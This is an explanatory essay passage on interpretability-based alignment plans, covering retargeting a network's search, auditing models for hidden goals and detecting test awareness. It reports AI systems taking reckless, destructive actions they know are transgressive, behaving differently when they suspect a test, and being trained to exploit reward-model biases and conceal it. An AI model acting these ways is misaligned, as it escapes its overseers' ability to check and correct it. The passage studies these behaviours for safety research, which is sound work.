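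Even a direction that people have read correctly may be hard to use for editing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to edit Claude's planned rhyme, but the edit often failed. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several words, or that the reconstructed activation may have been inexact.

### Is there a search to redirect?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised two objections in the comments on the 2022 proposal. The first is that general-purpose search is a very specific guess about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. The second is that search is slow. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever produced those plans, and changing the goal used to choose among them may achieve little.

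Wentworth replied that efficient search relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, rather than on listing plans, and that general methods can produce these heuristics for many goals. For example, someone planning a route through a maze can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to judge roughly which paths to try first. The same rule works for any start and finish. Wentworth expects useful heuristics to depend mainly on the environment, so most of them would still work if the goal changed.

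Shah then asked which part of the system people would redirect, since if the network uses search as a subroutine, the part that needs aligning is the one that decides which problems to send to it. Wentworth answered that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that people should change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall goal. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure and saw no strong reason the plan would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training and only a little on search.

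The chess program Stockfish supports Shah's view. Another commenter pointed out that its search could easily be given a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but that its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are all about winning, so it would need new ones to pursue that goal well. A different commenter replied that such specialised systems wouldn't be general enough to pose most of the danger. Search can be redirected in both the maze and the chess program, but they differ in how much skill carries over to the new goal. Nobody has shown which of them a large language model resembles more.

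Shah's second objection was that the plan gets nothing from weak tools. He contrasted it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if a debater could prove only that certain neurons were active, it could cite that activity as evidence that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Debate can therefore make some use of level 2 evidence, but partly understanding a search process does not help someone rewrite its goal. Wentworth agreed that both objections were cruxes.

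A third commenter suggested a compromise in which people who could read the search's goal but not safely change it would keep adjusting and restarting training until the right goal appeared. This avoids imprecise edits but gives up the control that made the original plan attractive, because training again determines which goal the system gets. If people keep rejecting networks whose goals look wrong, they may end up with one whose goal they have misread.

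### Are values in one place?

A commenter on the 2025 update objected that a mind's values are spread untidily across habits, drives, principles and ways of settling conflicts between them. If so, giving a mind a precise new value might be about as hard as building a new mind.

The commenter asked readers to imagine a clever person who will spend 50 years alone on a well-stocked island, and to imagine editing that person to spend much of the time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person will wonder why they are working on it. An edit that prevented such questions would probably also make them worse at solving the problem, because mathematicians have to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. The commenter thought people might one day be able to redirect someone for ten minutes, but that over longer periods the person's old values would take over again.

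In 2022 Shah asked whether people with complete tools for reading and editing the brain could redirect an adult human, and said he expected not. Wentworth expected that they could. He pointed out that people take on very varied tasks and work out how to do them. For example, a colleague had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and get books shipped abroad by Christmas. Something in the colleague's mind accepts new goals all the time. Wentworth added that people mostly act from habit and use this ability only occasionally. If the ability were fixed on one permanent goal, the person would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

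This reply is convincing for short tasks, but the colleague took on those jobs for his own reasons and could have dropped them, so it doesn't show that a mind has a place for an ultimate goal. Someone else who answered the 2025 objection argued that people can imagine having different goals and plan for them nearly as well as for their real goals. An edit might start that process and keep it running forever. The original commenter still considered a permanent change very hard, but after several hours of thought became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem.

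### Leaving the choice of concept to training

A plan that needs only convergence would work without anyone looking inside the network. If the network already has a concept close to "what the user wants", ordinary training with human feedback may be enough to make it act on that concept. Wentworth calls this "alignment by default". In principle it needs little feedback, since the feedback only has to pick out a concept the network already has. A plain instruction works in a similar way, because the network itself connects the words to its concepts.

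Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working, although he expects the natural abstraction part to hold. If the probability of convergence is the illustrative 0.8, a 10% chance overall implies a 12.5% chance that training picks out the right concept and the network acts on it. His main worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people make predictable errors when they rate answers. The concept that best predicts their ratings therefore includes those errors, much as the best-scoring reporter in the vault example predicts what people will believe.

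A network can also have the right concept without acting on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The model behaved well in most cases, and its results were more aligned than those of other developers' models. Convergence on the concept of a forbidden action may have helped produce this good behaviour, but it wasn't enough to prevent the reckless and destructive actions.

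Some concepts may not be shared. One commenter on *The Plan* suggested that love and humour depend on how human minds work, and so may be natural for people but not for AI systems. Another replied that having a concept of human values is different from being able to point at it. A system with a human-like mind would be more likely to have the concept, but would be no easier to point at it.

Someone who relies on convergence alone can check the result only by watching what the system does, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Anthropic looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 using descriptions of its activations. In an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

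Nobody knows whether the model represented the prompts as tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two changes that should affect this. They rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, and they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction linked to being tested. The share of flagged cases generally moved as expected. The researchers warn against treating these percentages as probabilities, because they sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each response and flagged the whole case if any description mentioned a test.

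### Reading without relying on convergence

Monitoring for dishonesty and auditing for hidden goals need extraction but not the general hypothesis that learners converge on the same concepts. To read deception in one network, the only concept people need to have in common with it is deception, and other networks don't need to have that concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal that earlier researchers had trained into it. Those researchers had invented an academic paper describing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They used synthetic documents to teach the model about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover the common cause of the odd behaviour.

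Auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without the descriptions they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

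This is progress, but a success rate of 15% is much more useful for finding a hidden goal than for ruling one out. Ten independent audits would succeed at least once about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80), but audits of one model with one tool are not independent, and all ten could miss a goal that the tool can't describe. Ruling out hidden goals requires a faithful account of everything in the network that could drive its behaviour, which is level 6 for the whole network. Sparse autoencoders are far from providing this, as the disagreement between runs on the same network shows.

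Auditors may also do well without looking inside a model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator that can use different sets of tools. Some tools that read the models' internals helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the models, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Several tools that worked well on their own didn't help once the investigator had to decide how to use them. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that learned it from documents.

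*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) relies on convergence between networks. The researchers describe a model's activations using features from a panel of reference models, then search what those features leave unexplained. They planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, which were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Features in the unexplained part were on average 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued its objective as in control answers. Suppressing these features while the model wrote its answer removed the behaviour completely and left the controls unchanged, but suppressing them while it read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

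The researchers chose objectives that no reference model had, and they already knew which prompts would reveal those objectives. If every model on the panel had the same bad goal, the shared features would probably explain it, and the audit would miss it. Stronger convergence between networks makes this more likely for goals that arise from ordinary training.

| Plan and step | Does it need convergence? | Level it needs |
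|---|---|---|
| Retarget the Search: find the target concept | Yes, between people and the network | 3, identified |
| Retarget the Search: find the search and its goal | No, but the network must have developed a search | 5, causally used |
| Retarget the Search: connect them | Yes, including in new situations | 6, faithfully explained |
| Read the search's goal and retrain if it is wrong | Yes, enough for people to recognise the goal | 5 |
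| Ordinary training or plain instructions | Yes | Nobody has to show any level, but the network must in fact use the concept |
| Flag possible dishonesty | Only on the concept in question | 2, accessible, on the inputs that the monitor will see |
| Audit: raise a suspicion | Only on the concept in question | 2 |
| Audit: confirm that a goal drives behaviour | Only on the concept in question | 5 |
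| Audit: rule out hidden goals | On every goal that people would have to recognise | 6, for the whole network |
| Audit against reference models | Yes, between networks | 2 to find a difference, 5 to suppress it |

### Making networks readable by design

Instead of improving the tools, developers could train networks that are easier to read. Some ways of doing this would weaken the reasons to expect convergence.

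Rotating a finished network's activations and correcting the next layer's weights is safe in this respect, because the network still computes the same thing. But someone must already know velocity's direction to put it in its own entry this way. Training a separate model to describe the activations also leaves the network unchanged, so any failure comes from the separate model.

Another option is to penalise the total size of a layer's entries during training, in the hope that each concept will get its own entry. For a gear with velocity 3 at normal temperature (T = 0), network A's activation is (3, 0), so its total is 3. Rotating the activation by 45 degrees gives two entries of size 2.12, which total 4.24, so the penalty favours the readable network. For a gear with velocity 3 and temperature 5, however, A's total is 8, while the rotated network's entries of 5.66 and 1.41 total only 7.07.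 If most gears are both fast and hot, the penalty favours the rotated network, which blends velocity and temperature.

A moderate penalty that only changes the axes leaves convergence intact. A stronger penalty can make the network drop weak features, or replace velocity and temperature with separate entries for particular kinds of gear. Each entry may then be easy to label, but the network no longer has a single velocity variable that people could edit.

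Developers could also reserve an entry for each concept on a list and train those entries on human labels. This makes the concepts easy to find, but the labels determine what the entries mean. Like the probe trained only on gears from the cold workshop, the "velocity" entry may mix velocity with temperature. People hope that a natural abstraction will carry over to new situations because the network formed it while learning to predict the world. There is less reason to hope this for an entry trained to match labels.

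The network may also hide other information in a reserved entry. Suppose velocities are whole numbers and the network stores a gear with velocity 3 and temperature 5 as 3.005. Someone reading the entry gets the velocity almost exactly right, while later layers use the decimals to recover the temperature. The entry would pass an accuracy test at level 2, but the claim that the network uses only velocity from that entry would fail at level 6.

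Wentworth warns in *The Plan* that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that the problem determines which concepts work well. In his reading of AI's history, researchers who wrote concepts into their systems by hand mostly chose badly, and networks that found their own concepts outperformed those systems but didn't make the concepts visible to people. He thinks researchers repeat the mistake when they decide in advance that neurons or directions are a network's natural units. He takes a neuron that responds to several unrelated things as a sign that they chose the wrong unit.

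He also thinks that networks may contain more readable structure than they seem to. Random mutations can make almost any regulatory gene control any other, yet evolved gene networks are full of patterns that biologists can understand. If training also produces such patterns, developers could encourage structure that would have formed anyway, for example with a mild preference for few active entries, and leave what each entry represents to be learned from the data. Most of the argument for convergence would still apply. People would still have to find out what the entries mean, which a list of reserved concepts was supposed to make unnecessary.
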